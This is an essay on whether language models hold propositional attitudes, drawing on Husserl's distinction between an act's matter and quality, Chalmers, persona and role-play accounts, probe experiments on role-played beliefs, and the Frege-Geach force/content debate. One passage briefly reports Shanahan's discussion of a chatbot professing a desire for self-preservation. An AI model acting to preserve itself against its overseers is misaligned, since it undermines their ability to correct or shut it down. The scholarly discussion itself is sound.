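# Attributing propositional attitudes to language models and the distinction between content and attitude

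## What it means to say that a model believes, doubts or hopes something

Propositional attitudes are states such as belief, doubt, hope and desire, in which a subject takes a stance toward something that can be true or false. People often use them to explain behavior, as in "She took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry." A language model is a computer system that learns from a large body of human writing how to continue a text. Chatbots built from such models also describe themselves as believing, doubting and hoping. Philosophers disagree about whether these systems have attitudes at all. Even those who think they do face the narrower question of whether an observer can tell an attitude apart from its content.

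Suppose a model writes, in three separate conversations, "I affirm that there are intelligent beings on Mars", "I doubt that there are intelligent beings on Mars" and "I hope that there are intelligent beings on Mars". Only the verb changes. The example goes back to Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who used it to distinguish what a mental act is about from what kind of act it is. Each sentence is a *self-report*, in which the model ascribes an attitude to itself.

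### Subject, attitude, proposition

Philosophers write the general form of such reports as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that expresses a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life", which is similar to the Martian one.

The *proposition* is the content of the attitude, or what someone believes, doubts or hopes. Sentences with the same meaning express the same proposition, so a model that expressed its doubt in German instead of English would doubt the same thing. The proposition is true or false regardless of anyone's attitude toward it. If a lander found a city under the Martian ice tomorrow, an affirmation that one exists would turn out right, a doubt would turn out wrong, and a hope would come true.

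Affirming something is an act, whereas believing it is a state. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, someone who asserts something expresses a belief, provided that the speaker is sincere and understands the words. We usually take both conditions for granted with human speakers, but most of the dispute about language models is over whether they meet them.

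Attitudes differ in what follows when they don't match the world. If a model believes that there are intelligent beings on Mars and there are none, it is mistaken. If it desires that there be some and there are none, its desire is unsatisfied, but it has made no mistake. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief ought to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. Doubt is like belief in this respect, since facts about Mars can show a doubt to be misplaced. Hope is like desire, but it also depends on how likely the subject thinks the proposition is. A person who is certain that Mars is empty can wish it were otherwise but can hardly *hope* that it is inhabited. An experimenter testing whether a model hopes for something can therefore also check how likely the model takes it to be.

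A subject's *credence*, or degree of belief, in a proposition is how likely the subject takes it to be, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). One standard way to measure credence is by betting. Someone who would pay at most two cents for a ticket worth a dollar if there are intelligent beings on Mars has a credence of 0.02 that there are. "Doubt" can mean a credence near zero, or one near the middle in someone who cannot decide. Someone can also have a high credence in a proposition without believing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many people find it natural that the holder of one ticket in a huge fair lottery should have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still not flatly believe it.

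The attitude can matter more than the content. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system that believes a war or an earthquake has occurred is very different from one that has the war or earthquake as a goal. Or the system may only be supposing it, to work out what would follow. An engineer who found only the content would not know whether it belonged to a forecast, a plan or a hypothetical. Finding only the concepts would tell her even less, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

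Chalmers also offers a way to talk about this without first deciding whether machines have minds. He proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", a loose category that includes the goals and world-models engineers already ascribe to their systems. On this usage, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. We can see that these contents have different roles, and that swapping the roles would make it a different machine, without assuming that the thermostat has a mental life.

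### How a model comes to write "I doubt"

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers depending on the surrounding tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), the activations for "it" come to carry information about "class" in this way. The model uses its activations to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

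Suppose a user has asked about Mars and the answer so far is the single word "I". The model gives some probability to "doubt", some to "hope" and some to "think". The software picks one, and a few steps later the model gives a high probability to "Mars". The same procedure produces the attitude verb and the name of the planet, and nothing in it marks the verb as a report of the model's own condition. The sentence would look the same whether training had made the choice of verb depend on some such condition or only on how people tend to write about Martians.

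Token probabilities concern which string comes next, so they differ from credences, which concern whether a proposition is true, even though both are numbers between 0 and 1. For example, a model halfway through a pastiche of H. G. Wells may give "Mars" a very high probability after "there are intelligent beings on", but that probability would reflect the genre. The philosophers Keeling and Street, as reported by Millière and Buckner, call deriving credences from token probabilities a "bridging problem" and regard it as intractable.

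The model's *weights*, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a collection of human text, often trillions of words long. The resulting model continues documents plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. In posttraining, developers train it further on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked, and it begins to reply as a helpful assistant.

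The objective used to train a language model does not fully describe what the trained model does. Some critics overlook this, as well as the effects of posttraining, when they argue that a model first trained to predict tokens only ever predicts tokens and so cannot believe anything. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". They are right that it fails, but its failure is no reason to think that the model has beliefs. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find out what goes on inside it.

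An older distinction separates *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from *dispositional* ones, which persist even when inactive. A woman who has hoped since childhood that there is life on Mars still has that hope while she is asleep. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones, though the match is rough. A single self-report cannot show which kind of attitude it reflects. A model that writes "I doubt that there are intelligent beings on Mars" may be drawing on something stable that it would bring to any conversation on the subject, or on something that the user's leading question set up and that will vanish when the conversation ends.

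### Attitudes held and attitudes represented

A novelist can write a character, Anna, who doubts that there are intelligent beings on Mars. The novelist has to keep track of this doubt, because it affects what Anna will say to an astronomer later in the book, but need not share it. The novelist *represents* a doubt that Anna, in the story, *holds*. Anna's attitude is doubt, and its content is that there are intelligent beings on Mars. For the novelist, the doubt is part of the content, which is *that Anna doubts that there are intelligent beings on Mars*. A doubt can also be part of the content when someone thinks about herself. She can represent herself as doubting something, say so, and be wrong about whether she doubts it.

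Representing attitudes helps a model predict human text, because attitudes explain so much of what people write. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Jacob Andreas, 2022) gives a simple account of how text is produced. A writer has beliefs about the state of the world and desires about how it should be. From these the writer forms intentions, including intentions to communicate, and the intentions produce the words. A model therefore predicts the words better if it can infer the beliefs and desires of a hypothetical author from the text so far. On this account, the model does not assume any particular set of beliefs at the start, and the context narrows down the possibilities. For example, if a document opens by mocking astronomers who reported canals on Mars, "I doubt" becomes a more likely continuation than "I affirm".

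Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, discuss a story continued by a model that had undergone only pretraining. In the opening they gave the model, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but does not know something about him. The model continued that David had been seeking the same job for months and gave her a lukewarm reference. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that to write this, the model has to keep track of what each character believes and wants. In their view, posttraining refines one of the characters the model can portray, which they call the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly deal with that character. They think it is sensible to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, just as one talks about David's, but are much warier of ascribing beliefs to the underlying network.

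If they are right, the "I" in "I doubt that there are intelligent beings on Mars" might refer to the network or to the Assistant. Chalmers favours a narrower subject. In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he ascribes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation. The choice of subject affects whether the Mars reports conflict. A single subject that affirmed and doubted the same proposition at the same time would be inconsistent. If each of the three conversations has its own subject, the reports conflict no more than they would if they came from three different people.

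An older, more deflationary approach is to describe the chatbot as playing a role. Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommended this in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) because it lets people keep using words like "knows" and "thinks" without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks. In a later paper, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan treats a simple chatbot's professed desire for self-preservation as "mere" role play. But he argues that literal talk of belief becomes more legitimate when a system can consult the outside world, and that a longer lifetime with persistent memory might make literal talk of desire more legitimate too. Many systems now have tools and some form of memory, so his caution about simple chatbots does not fully apply to them.

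The comparison with human players has a limit, though. In an example from *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Callum and Roberta are playing Dungeons & Dragons, and Roberta plays a queen. We can predict the game by positing four minds, those of the two players and their two characters, or by positing only the players' minds. The two-mind account does better when the pretence breaks, for instance when Roberta has the queen do something absurdly out of character and Callum stops to object. The queen's states depend on Roberta's, and Roberta has attitudes of her own whether or not she is playing. With a chatbot, it is unclear whether anything corresponds to Roberta. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has ends of its own and playacts the Assistant, or works like a simulation engine, with no purposes beyond running the character.

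Experiments can help distinguish holding an attitude from representing it, at least for belief. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures, and some generic characters of the same eras, who would have believed things now known to be false. A model playing Darwin, for example, might assert that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. The researchers then read the model's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones, and scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character exchanges per character, the larger of their two models answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time, but its average score for falsehoods the character would have accepted rose by only 0.05.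 When the researchers presented one of those falsehoods as the model's own statement and then objected that many experts disagree, the model maintained the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for truths the character would also have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character.

That looks like a belief the model represents but does not hold, though the line is not sharp. When Sturgeon and colleagues used a heavier training method, first on a written account of the character's worldview and then on the character's own self-descriptions, the larger model defended the period falsehoods 62% of the time and its scores moved further toward the true end. They concede that the probe may be picking up how coherent or likely a statement sounds, and they use "belief" as shorthand for the probe scores and the behaviour together. Because the scores run from false to true, they could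 not show whether the model in the role of Darwin *hopes* that there is an aether.

When a model writes one of the three sentences about Mars, it may have an attitude of its own to the proposition that there are intelligent beings there, or it may only represent somebody as having one. Philosophers' theories of belief differ over how to decide between these. Even if the model does have an attitude, a reader may not be able to learn from the self-report which one it is. The model could have a stable and very low credence in Martians, with no preference either way, and still write "I hope" because that is how a friendly assistant talks.

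## Husserl on the matter and the quality of an act

In the fifth of his *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901), Husserl asks what an act of consciousness consists of. An act, in his sense, is a conscious experience of something, such as seeing a tree, wishing for rain or judging that the earth is round. The pain of a burn is also conscious, but Husserl classes it as a sensation rather than an act because the pain on its own is not about anything.

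### Quality and matter

In *The Shorter Logical Investigations*, an abridged translation, Husserl (2001) compares the assertion that 2 × 2 = 4 with the assertion that Ibsen is the principal founder of modern dramatic realism. The two have almost nothing in common except that both are assertions, and he calls this shared character their *quality*. An act's quality makes it a judgement, a wish, a question or some other kind of act. The two assertions differ in their *matter*, in the sense of a lecture's subject matter.

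The Martian example keeps the matter fixed and changes the quality. One person can merely think of there being intelligent beings on Mars, without taking a view, which Husserl calls having a *presentation*. Others can assert that there are such beings, ask whether there are, or wish that there were. Husserl writes out all four sentences in full because he takes the likeness in their grammar as a clue to a likeness between the acts. He admits that matter and quality are hard to tell apart in a single judgement. We can distinguish them by comparing acts of different kinds and finding what stays the same.

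Husserl distinguishes the matter of an act from its object, because two acts can have the same quality and the same object and still differ. *Equilateral triangle* and *equiangular triangle* pick out the same figures, but thinking of a triangle as having equal sides differs from thinking of it as having equal angles. Husserl also gives the pair "the victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo", which both describe Napoleon. A Prussian who died in 1810 could have hated the victor at Jena without having any feelings about the vanquished at Waterloo.

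The matter therefore fixes both which object an act is about and what the act presents that object as. McIntyre and Smith illustrate this in *Theory of Intentionality* (1989) with Oedipus, who wanted to marry the Queen and did not want to marry his mother. The Queen was his mother, so if we name her without saying how he thought of her, we cannot say whether he wanted to marry her.

When someone judges that the knife is on the table, the object of the whole judgement is a state of affairs, the knife's being on the table. Someone who wishes that the knife were on the table wishes for that same state of affairs, not for the knife, and another person might assert or doubt it. Husserl's matter is close to a proposition in this respect, but it is a feature of one person's act at one time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* explains that, on his view, a proposition is a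 type that many such features can instantiate, much as two flags can be the same shade of red. If two people wish for life on Mars, each wish has its own matter, but both matters instantiate the same proposition.

For Husserl, two presentations have the same matter only if each, taken alone, would support exactly the same statements about the thing. Presenting a length as *a* + *b* units therefore differs in matter from presenting it as *b* + *a* units, even though the length is the same. "We shall have rain" and "The weather is becoming rainy" also differ in matter. An experimenter who compared a model's doubt that we shall have rain with its hope that the weather is becoming rainy would have changed the matter as well as the quality.

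Husserl calls the union of quality and matter the *intentional essence* of an act. Other features of an act, such as the vividness of an accompanying picture, are not part of this essence. If one person who wishes for life on Mars pictures a city in detail and another has only the bare thought, they have the same wish. Husserl also suggests, tentatively, that differences in intensity belong to the sensations that accompany an act and not to its quality, which leaves no obvious place in the scheme for a credence of 0.02. He distinguishes surmising from judging, but he treats them as different kinds of act rather than as points on a scale.

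### What "separable" can mean

Neither matter nor quality can occur alone. Husserl argues that a judgement that judged nothing in particular would not be a judgement, and he finds it just as unthinkable that a matter should occur without being the matter of some presentation, judgement, wish or other act. He calls both *moments*, parts that cannot exist outside the whole they belong to. He compares them to the direction and acceleration of a motion, which we can tell apart but cannot separate from the motion itself.

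Husserl's term for this kind of dependence is *foundation*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general definition. Let *a* be an object of kind F, *b* an object of a different kind G, and *c* a whole of kind H. Then *a* is founded in *b*, relative to *c*, if and only if

1. there is an essential law by which, for every *x* of kind F, there is a *y* of kind G and a whole *z* of kind H that has both *x* and *y* as proper parts; and
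2. *a* and *b* are both proper parts of *c*.

If F stands for qualities, G for matters and H for acts, the law implies that every quality needs a matter. If we exchange F and G, it implies that every matter needs a quality. But it never requires a particular matter or quality. Wishing needs a matter, but *that it will rain* would do as well as *that there are intelligent beings on Mars*.

We can picture Husserl's distinction as a table with a row for each quality and a column for each matter. Every act has both a quality and a matter, so it occupies a cell. Husserl holds that every quality can combine with every reference to an object, which would make every cell a possible act.

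Whether an attitude is separable from its content therefore depends on what we mean by "separable". Husserl accepts *independent variation*. The attitude can change while the content stays the same, as in the Martian sentences, and the content can change while the attitude stays the same, as in the assertions about arithmetic and Ibsen. He rejects *existence apart*, the idea that a content could occur with no attitude or an attitude with no content. He does not address *separate realisation*, the idea that different parts or features of the system carry the content and the attitude. He sets out to describe experiences as we live through them and leaves the mechanisms behind them to others. He similarly remarks that someone who describes a spoken sound purely as heard will find no vibrations in the air and no organs of hearing.

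Husserl's claim that matter and quality cannot exist apart does not settle whether they are realised separately either. His own comparison with motion can illustrate this. A moving car's speed and direction cannot exist apart, but the driver controls one with a pedal and the other with a wheel. A billiard ball gets both its speed and its direction from one stroke of the cue. A neuroscientist would not refute Husserl by finding that one brain region handled wishing and another handled the content about Mars, or by finding no such division.

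### Brentano's thesis

Husserl next asks how matter and quality are related. They might be two aspects of an act, as colour and shape are two aspects of a thing we see, or the matter might itself be a complete act underlying the other. His teacher Franz Brentano had held that every mental phenomenon either is a presentation or rests on one. On this view, a woman who wishes for intelligent life on Mars has a presentation of such life, and her wish gets its object from that presentation. A judgement and a question about the same thing would rest on the same presentation.

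Part of this thesis is hard to deny, since nobody can wish for something she has no idea of. But the thesis also covers judging and perceiving. It implies that anyone who asserts that there are intelligent beings on Mars also has a neutral presentation of them, to which she adds conviction.

Staiti (2023), in *Presentations and evaluations*, reconstructs Husserl's objection as a dilemma. If a mere presentation is simple, with no distinction between its quality and its matter, then presenting the Pope and presenting the king are different varieties of presenting, as red and blue are different colors. Desiring cake and desiring wine, however, are the same kind of desiring and differ only in what is desired, as a red flag and a red strawberry share a color. Presentations would therefore have an odd structure that no other act shares. If a mere presentation instead has both a quality and a matter,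 as other acts do, then at least one quality can join a matter directly, with no other act in between. Brentano then has to explain why the quality of judging cannot do the same.

Husserl also looks for the neutral layer in a case where it should be easy to find. A visitor to a waxworks sees a lady on the stairs who seems to know him, then realises that she is a wax figure. Husserl denies that the visitor has merely lost his belief and kept a presentation that was there all along. In the new experience, seeing a wax figure conflicts with seeming to see a lady, and the earlier experience did not contain that conflict. The lady looks the same, so the matter is the same. The visitor first took her to be real and now takes her to be a fiction, and neither experience is part of the other.

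Husserl concludes that Brentano's thesis uses "presentation" in two senses. In the claim that an act may *be* a presentation, the word refers to a kind of act, the one we perform when we understand a sentence without judging it. The claim that all other acts *rest* on a presentation is self-evident only if the word means matter. Every act has a matter, but this doesn't mean that every act contains an act of mere understanding, which is itself a quality, alongside judging and wishing. So for Husserl, merely entertaining the proposition that there are intelligent beings on Mars involves a quality as well as a content. The dispute over force and content that goes back to Frege has not settled whether he is right.

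### Objectifying acts and their critics

Husserl keeps a restricted form of Brentano's idea, on which every act either is an *objectifying act* or contains one with the same matter. Objectifying acts set an object before us, either as existing or with its existence left open. When we perceive, remember or judge, we normally take the object to exist or to be the case, which Husserl calls *positing* it. We don't posit it when we merely understand something or get lost in a novel. Each judgement has a non-positing counterpart with the same matter.

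Judging is already an objectifying act, so it doesn't have to be based on another act, as wishing, wanting and rejoicing do. Husserl thinks that joy that there are intelligent beings on Mars requires the conviction that there are, whereas a wish for them requires only the thought that there are. The conviction doesn't depend on the joy, because it can remain after the joy fades.

This adds a condition to the table. Someone in the cell for wishing that there were intelligent beings on Mars must also be in another cell in the same column, either in the row for judging or in the row for some other objectifying quality. An act with a given matter can still have any quality, but some qualities cannot occur without others.

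Doubt is harder to place. Husserl lists doubts with surmises, questions and wishes as acts that a judgement can support, and leaves open how far the class of positing acts extends. But doubt, like belief, ought to fit the facts, which suggests that it belongs with judging rather than wishing.

Scholars still disagree about whether an emotion or a desire must contain a complete and independent objectifying act. According to Staiti, John Drummond and Sonja Rinofner-Kreidl think it need not. Drummond thinks an emotion needs only the sort of matter that an objectifying act has. He worries that an emotion containing a complete and independent act would lack any real unity. He also thinks our experience has an emotional side from the beginning, rather than starting with neutral facts to which we then add feelings.

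Staiti replies that Husserl meant a complete objectifying act, and argues on his behalf that a matter does not refer to an object until something determines whether the act takes the object to be real, imaginary or merely supposed. The matter cannot determine this by itself, because a piece of cake can have the same colour, size and smell whether we see it or imagine it. According to Staiti, emotions and desires cannot determine it either, so an objectifying act must do so.

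The premise about emotions and desires looks weakest, because hope, unlike a mere wish, depends on how likely the subject thinks the hoped-for outcome is. Staiti could say that a separate act of supposing accounts for this dependence and that hope only adds the wanting. A critic could answer that treating something as an open possibility is part of hoping.

Staiti replies to Drummond that an experience can have layers that nobody feels as layers. This is fair, but slightly awkward for a defender of Husserl, who rejected Brentano's extra layer in perception partly because careful description did not reveal one. The claim that an experience has layers is better supported in the case of joy, where we can lose the feeling and keep the belief.

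Husserl revised the scheme in *Ideas* (1913). The matter became the *sense*, meaning the object just as the act intends it, and the quality became the *thetic character*, the way the act posits that object, for instance as certain, doubtful or desirable. He also came to hold that all acts, including emotions, are objectifying. Some scholars think this leaves his theory at an impasse, while Staiti argues that the conflict with the earlier view is only apparent. The revision matters less for whether the two components can vary independently, since both versions allow it.

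### Expressing a wish and reporting one

Husserl's distinction between an act and its neutral counterpart is easy to confuse with the distinction between an act and a thought about it. A person can turn a judgement into mere understanding by dropping the conviction and keeping the matter. She can do this only once, because no conviction is left to drop. But she can also think *about* her judgement, then think about that thought, and so on without end. Husserl writes this series as O, P(O), P(P(O)), where O is any object and P(O) is a presentation of it. If O is a wish, P(O) is an act with a different matter, which concerns the wish. P(O) is not itself a wish, even a weakened or neutral one. The novelist's thought about Anna's doubt is also a presentation of another act.

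In the last chapter of the Sixth Investigation, Husserl asks which of these a person puts into words when she utters a wish or a question. His examples include "May heaven help us!" and "Is π a transcendental number?" In the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, such sentences are neither true nor false. They express a wish or a question just as a statement expresses a judgement. The logician Bernard Bolzano held instead that someone who asks how the diameter of a circle is related to its circumference asserts that she wants to know, and that her assertion is false if she does not.

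We can apply the two views to "I wish that there were intelligent beings on Mars".

| What the speaker does | Quality | Matter | If she has no such wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expresses a wish | wishing | that there are intelligent beings on Mars | she is insincere |
| She judges that she has a wish | judging | that she wishes there were intelligent beings on Mars | her judgement is false |

If she is judging, the attitude word expresses part of the matter of her act. Her act has the same quality as the judgement that 2 × 2 = 4 and differs from it only in what it is about.

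Husserl says he once found the Aristotelian view unavoidable, and he gives the arguments that had persuaded him. If every question were short for "I am asking whether...", then every statement would be short for "I am asserting that...". That longer sentence is also a statement, so it would need expanding too, and so on without end. Also, someone who says that gold is yellow is talking about a metal, not about her own act of judging. Finally, naming a wish is different from wishing, since people can name wishes they never had.

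He then finds a gap in these arguments. "There are intelligent beings on Mars" can be false while "I judge that there are intelligent beings on Mars" is true, so a statement cannot be a report of the speaker's judgement. But "Are there intelligent beings on Mars?" means much the same as "I should like to know whether there are intelligent beings on Mars". The infinite regress arises only if we expand statements, so a philosopher can still treat questions and wishes as reports. Naming a wish does not always exclude wishing either, since a person can have a wish, notice it and name it at the same time.

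Husserl's final view is closer to Bolzano's. In the chapter's title, he calls non-objectifying acts "apparent" fulfilments of meaning. On his account, a wish-sentence gets its meaning from an objectifying act that takes the speaker's wish as its object. The speaker notices her wish and affirms it, but she need not make a full subject-predicate statement about herself.

If Husserl is right, a sincere "I hope" is only indirect evidence of hope, even in a human being. It directly expresses the speaker's judgement that she hopes, which could be mistaken. "I affirm that there are intelligent beings on Mars" is more complicated, because a speaker may use it to make a claim about Mars or to report something about herself that would be true even if Mars had no such beings. Anyone checking the sentence first has to decide which of the two to check.

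### Applying the distinction to machines

Husserl meant his account to apply beyond human beings. He writes that other creatures might have different faculties and "gaze upon other 'worlds'", but that the basic laws of thought would still hold for them as long as they have intentional experiences. A machine could meet this condition only if it had experiences, and producing words on a screen would not be enough.

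According to McIntyre and Smith, words can nevertheless be about things, but like photographs and symbols, they represent something only because people with minds interpret them. Otherwise they are just marks on paper. Philosophers call this kind of representation *derived intentionality*, in contrast to the intrinsic intentionality of mental states. When a model writes "I hope that there are intelligent beings on Mars", a reader can understand the words as expressing a hope, as she could if she found them in an anonymous book. But taken strictly, Husserl's theory implies that the text has neither quality nor matter of its own.

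Husserl's remarks about pictures also make it difficult to find a quality in the network that produced the text. He argues that one thing is a picture of another only if somebody takes it as one, however closely the two resemble each other, and he says the same about signs. By this reasoning, a pattern of activations that reliably accompanies talk of Mars would not be about Mars *for the network* just because an engineer could use it as a sign of Mars. It would have to be part of the network's own experience, and nobody has established that the network has experiences.

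McIntyre and Smith place the burden of proof on those who say that computers can duplicate intentional states, who would have to show how running a program could produce states with intrinsic intentionality. Many people think this cannot be shown. As McIntyre and Smith read him, Husserl seems to have believed that only conscious states are intentional. They see no need for this condition, because unconscious beliefs and desires, if there are any, would also be about things. If they are right, a lack of consciousness would not by itself prevent a model from having attitudes, though its states would still need intrinsic intentionality.

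An investigator can also use Husserl's structure while setting these questions aside, as Chalmers does when he assigns generalized attitudes to a thermostat. She would then look for matter and quality in a model's states without claiming that the states are experiences. She would still need Husserl's method of comparison, because a single reply about Mars can't show which part of the model's state corresponds to the doubt and which to the Martians. She has to vary the attitude while keeping the content fixed, then vary the content while keeping the attitude fixed, and check whether anything present when the model doubts that there are Martians recurs when it doubts that it will rain.

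Husserl's account of wishes also predicts that if a model hopes, in this borrowed sense, that there are intelligent beings on Mars, it should have a state that represents this as at least possible, and that state should be able to persist without the hope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, for Husserl, an experience of pleasure and the belief that supports it must belong to the same stream of consciousness. An investigator who has set consciousness aside needs a substitute for the stream, such as the network, the Assistant character or a single conversation. Otherwise she might find the belief in one subject and the hope in another and wrongly combine them.

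When the attitude word becomes part of the matter, the investigator could also mistake a difference in matter for a difference in quality. Suppose a model is in one internal state when it writes "Anna doubts that there are intelligent beings on Mars" and in another when it writes "Anna hopes that there are intelligent beings on Mars". The two states may differ only in what they represent about Anna. The same could be true if the subject were "I". To establish a difference in quality, the investigator would have to show that the model treats the proposition about Mars differently in the two cases, for example by relying on it in one but not the other.

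Husserl's structure loses the certainty he claimed for it when it is applied to a language model. He thought that anyone who reflected on real or imagined experiences could see that a quality without a matter is impossible. But such reflection only tells us about experiences, so an investigator cannot rely on it unless she assumes that the network has them. She might find a stored content that has no effect on what the model does, or a tendency to hedge that is the same for every topic. Husserl could refuse to call either an act, but she would still have found them. She can also investigate whether attitude and content are realised separately, a question he left alone, by altering one part of the network and seeing whether the attitude, the content, or both change.

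## Whether a content can be had without an attitude

Husserl held that a content always comes with some attitude, even if it is only the attitude of someone who understands a sentence without judging whether it is true. The best-known argument for separating content from attitude comes from logic. It starts by distinguishing the content of an utterance from its *force*, which makes it an assertion, a question or an order.

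### The Frege-Geach argument

Suppose someone reasons as follows:

1. If there is ice at the poles of Mars, settlers could melt it for water.
2. There is ice at the poles of Mars.
3. So settlers could melt it for water.

Logicians call this pattern *modus ponens*: if p then q; p; so q. In line 2 the speaker asserts p, that there is ice at the poles. She does not assert it in line 1, which she could accept even if she thought that Mars had no ice. Yet the conclusion follows only if "there is ice at the poles of Mars" has the same content in both lines.

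The content p must be the same whether or not anyone asserts it, because modus ponens is valid. Someone who argues "if p, then q; p; so q" asserts p in the second premise but not in the first. If asserting a sentence changed its content, every such argument would fail in the same way as this one can: if Anna is at the bank, she can cash a cheque; Anna is at the bank; so she can cash a cheque. If the second premise means that Anna is sitting by a river, the conclusion doesn't follow. The force of an assertion must therefore be something in addition to p.

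Peter Geach published this argument in 1965 and took the idea from Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, Schmitz and Mras note that "or" and "not" support it too. Someone who says "Either there is ice at the poles or the photographs are misleading" asserts neither half. "And" is an exception, since someone who says that there is ice and dust on Mars asserts both. Actors on stage utter even whole sentences without asserting them. Frege distinguished grasping a thought, judging it to be true and asserting it, and in his notation he marked the judgement with a vertical stroke in front of the thought.

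The argument shows that a content can occur without the force of an assertion, but not that it can occur with no attitude at all, because the speaker of line 1 has to understand p to assert the conditional. Husserl could accept the whole argument and say that the speaker's attitude to p changes from mere understanding to judgement. García-Carpintero, in *Pretense, Cancellation, and the Act Theory of Propositions*, suggests that even this is too much, since the conditional does not make the water depend on anyone's entertaining a thought about ice. He is right about the conditional's content, but Husserl's claim is about the person who thinks it, and she does entertain the thought.

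### From assertions to beliefs and hopes

Geach's argument compares only an asserted p with an unasserted one. John Searle extended the distinction between force and content to hopes and orders. He wrote the general form of a speech act as F(p), where F is the force and p the content. A speaker can assert that Frank has closed the door, ask whether he has, or direct him to close it, and for Searle the content is the same each time. He later applied the same scheme to the mind, with a psychological mode such as believing or intending in place of the force. Sincerity connects speech acts to mental states in his theory. An assertion expresses a belief and a promise expresses an intention, and a speaker who lacks that belief or intention still asserts or promises, but insincerely.

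This goes well beyond Frege, who thought that an order contains a command and not a thought. In *Propositional Content*, a review of a book by the philosopher Peter Hanks, Stokke (2016) gives Hanks's names for the two claims involved. The *constitutive* claim is that a content as such is not assertive. The *taxonomic* claim is that speech acts with different forces share the same contents. The Frege-Geach argument supports the constitutive claim, but the taxonomic claim needs other support, such as how easily we say that one person wants what another believes has already happened.

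One claim could therefore be true of a language model without the other being true. If the model reliably draws the right conclusion from "if p then q" and "p", it treats p as the same content in both premises. But this would not be evidence that its hope that p, if it has one, has anything in common with its belief that p.

### Hanks on taking a position

Hanks rejects both claims. In the summary of a talk at the Collège de France, he argues that anything true or false must take a stand on how things are, and that we understand taking a stand only through assertion and judgement. If he is right, no content can be true or false without having force.

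In *Predication and the Frege-Geach Problem*, Reiland explains the argument with one of Hanks's comparisons. Anna is sorting marbles into a red pile and a pile for the rest. If she puts a green marble in the red pile, she has made a mistake. But if putting a marble in a pile involved no view about where it belonged, she would not have got anything wrong. Predicating a property of an object is supposed to be like sorting. If predicating involves no view about whether the object has the property, nothing could make it incorrect, and so nothing could make it false.

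Hanks uses this to solve an old problem about what makes a proposition more than a list. "Frank, closing, door" is a list, and it is neither true nor false. His answer is that somebody has to put the items together by predicating one of another. When Obama asserts that Clinton is eloquent, he refers to Clinton, expresses the property of eloquence and predicates the property of her. Hanks writes the type of act that Obama performs as

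⊢ ⟨Clinton, ELOQUENT⟩

and identifies the proposition with that type. He puts "?" in place of "⊢" for the question whether she is eloquent, and "!" for the order that she be eloquent. The type exists even if nobody ever performs the act, so Hanks allows for propositions that no one has believed. What he denies is that there is a neutral item which the assertion, the question and the order have in common and which is itself true or false.

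The marble argument shows only that someone who takes no view makes no mistake. A content might still be false when nobody has made a mistake. Someone who supposes that Mars has no ice, to see what would follow, supposes something false without getting anything wrong. Hanks can answer that we call the supposition false only because anyone who judged that Mars has no ice would be wrong. García-Carpintero thinks that no such explanation is necessary. On his view, a proposition is a way the world might be, and it applies to the world or fails to, as redness applies to some marbles whether or not anyone sorts them. He thinks we do need to explain how sentences and mental states come to have propositions as their contents.

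### Cancelled predication and Reiland's dilemma

On Hanks's theory, a speaker who says "If there is ice at the poles..." performs an act that commits her to there being ice, although she plainly has no such commitment. Negation is a worse problem for the theory because, as Reiland points out, she would have to judge that there is ice in order to judge that there isn't.

Hanks's solution is *cancellation*. In *On cancellation*, he says that someone who asserts that *a* is F or *b* is G does predicate F of *a*, but that the predication doesn't count as an assertion there and doesn't commit her. He marks this by writing "~" in front of the act, where the tilde stands for a context, not a further act. An actor who says on stage that Clinton is eloquent does exactly what Obama does, but the theatrical context removes the act's usual consequences.

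Reiland poses a dilemma about what cancellation does to the act. If it removes the predication, nothing holds the parts of the if-clause together, and the clause no longer has a content that could be true. If it removes only the commitment and leaves something that still represents the poles as icy, then a content can be true or false without any commitment, and force was never needed for that. The second option would return us to the view of Scott Soames, who also identifies propositions with acts of predication but thinks that predicating is neutral and that a person who judges adds her endorsement.

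Hanks replies that cancellation leaves the act whole and adds something to it. He compares predicating to a tackle in American football, which can score points only in a game. García-Carpintero objects that a tackle outside a game is like making the sounds of a sentence to practise pronunciation, which loses the content along with the force. Stokke asks why Hanks marks only the actor's context, with "~", when we could also write "+" in front of Obama's act to show that he performs it in an assertoric context. The act itself would then be neutral between "+" and "~", as Geach said propositions are.

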